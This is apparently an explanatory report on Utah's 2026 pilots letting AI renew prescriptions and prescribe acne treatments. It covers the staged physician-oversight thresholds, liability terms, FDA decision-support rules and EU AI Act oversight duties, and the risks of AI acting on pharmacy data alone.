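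Agreement with physicians doesn't show what happened to the patients. About three months into the programme, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The absence of incidents is weak reassurance in a small programme, because even 250 renewals without a serious harm would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 12 serious harms per 1,000 renewals.

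### What physicians objected to

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued that every refill requires rechecking the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added in June that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness.

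The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board mainly objected to what comes next, when the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy itself. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

The patient's regular doctor may also lose track of renewals. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although it sends the refill to Surescripts, where a connected record system can find it.

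### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to diagnose mild to moderate acne and choose a treatment. A patient scans her face with a phone app and fills in a medical history. The AI scores the severity of the acne and recommends one or more of eight creams and gels. The program must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

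Physicians do check these prescriptions, according to the state's own *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first stage, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Later, the AI prescribes first and physicians check afterwards. News reports differed on whether a physician was involved. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) announced prescribing "without direct human oversight", but explained further down that doctors would review the first 100 prescriptions.

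The state applies the same three stages to Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but asks for much closer agreement with physicians, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two programmes.

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Legion (psychiatric renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before sending | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 prescriptions |
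| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Physician reviews a monthly sample | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's 91% would have failed both of the other companies' tests. The tests aren't equally hard, since physicians may disagree more often about 191 drugs than about a few antidepressants. Still, a company can more easily argue that it has passed if its agreement states no pass mark. The office must approve each advance, which partly offsets this.

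The office also says the acne threshold applies across hundreds of cases, which seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100. Using only 100 cases would leave much uncertainty, because 95 agreements would be consistent with a true agreement rate of about 89% to 98%.

Acne is a sensible place to start. Nolla's chief executive says the side effects of the eight drugs are limited to irritated or dry skin, and patients can see whether the treatment works. As with the insulin program, mistakes are usually visible and easy to reverse. A wrongly renewed heart drug, however, may cause harm without warning. The state later removed one heart drug, flecainide, from Doctronic's list.

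### Licensing AI, or naming a physician

Utah suspended a rule but did not license the AI. Lawmakers in Idaho, Iowa and elsewhere have introduced bills that would license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, has drafted a model licensing bill that would hold a licensed AI to the standard of a reasonably prudent human provider.

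That standard would make the lack of a physical examination a legal problem for the company. A careful clinician who could not examine a patient with severe stomach pain would send him to someone who could. An AI that treated him from a chat alone might breach the standard, even if it diagnosed more accurately than physicians on average. But the standard would also excuse mistakes that a careful physician might make, including ones a better AI would have avoided.

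The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, issued guidance in 2024 that holds physicians responsible for the AI they use. It is less clear who is responsible when the patient is the only user. Utah is considering a physician-style licence for AI as one long-term model, according to *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board. The AI would go through FDA-evaluated training, then a "digital residency" monitored by the state. About 40 further pilot proposals were awaiting review at the time.

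For now, every prescription in Utah carries a licensed physician's name. According to the office's FAQ page, this physician is accountable for the order and licensing standards are unchanged. But in the Doctronic agreement, the state promises not to discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal was to be the named prescriber. A patient can still sue, so being named exposes the physician more to lawsuits than to professional discipline.

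Doctronic's terms of service could also have weakened that remedy. The office found that they denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the denial of liability and exempting renewals from the cap. By October, the acne programme's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), barred Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm from its AI's output.

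### What the FDA requires of decision support

A state can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software escapes FDA regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
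3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

Tools may be equally accurate and still differ on the fourth condition. A physician needs only a minute to recalculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score for the woman with black stools and see which of its nine inputs raised it, but she can't do the same for a model with 1,587 inputs. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

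The law requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so an explanation that no one reads meets the requirement. The exemption still favours the auxiliary role, because software that advises patients directly fails the third condition, however good its explanations are.

On that reading, Doctronic's renewal program would not qualify for the exemption once it acts alone, since no professional receives its advice. The acne program would probably fail the first condition too, because it analyses an image of the face to make a diagnosis. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, carried by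 ABC News, 2026). The program is therefore running because the FDA has chosen not to act, a decision it could reconsider after a serious injury.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

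The Act does not require a physician to approve each case. How much oversight it requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a hospital might comply by having staff handle exceptions and watch for faults. But a physician who signs 200 drafts an hour, or who has no power to switch the system off, would probably not provide effective oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those checks continue during the delay.

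### Acting on less data than a physician has

None of the permitted systems described here depends on a hospital's structured record. IDx-DR uses photographs, the acne program uses a face scan and a form, and Doctronic's AI uses structured pharmacy data, a photograph and the patient's answers. Regulators have therefore allowed AI to act with much less than a full record when the task is narrow. This counts against the claim that AI needs fuller records before it can do anything alone, but it provides little evidence about broader tasks.

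The state considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's full record. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record lacks, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes showing that another doctor has stopped the drug. The office concedes that these facts matter most in long-term illness, the kind Doctronic's renewals treat.

Still, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined both. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the programme is meant to help. Pharmacists in most states can also issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone, but they usually meet the patient, and Utah limits an emergency refill to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

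The office's other reason, that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, is less convincing. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant, and the office proposed requiring recent laboratory results for blood thinners and one diuretic. Doctronic's reviewers also asked for more information, such as laboratory results, in 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended.

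Suppose the woman with black stools had asked Doctronic to renew her blood thinner the day before she fainted. The pharmacy data would probably have shown the drug, which was missing from her emergency record. Under the office's proposed safeguards, the AI would also have asked about black stools and new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and would have sent her to a physician if she answered yes to either. But neither the pharmacy data nor her answers would have shown that her haemoglobin was falling. If she had not noticed the bleeding or thought to mention the ibuprofen, an AI acting alone could have renewed the drug that was making the bleeding worse.
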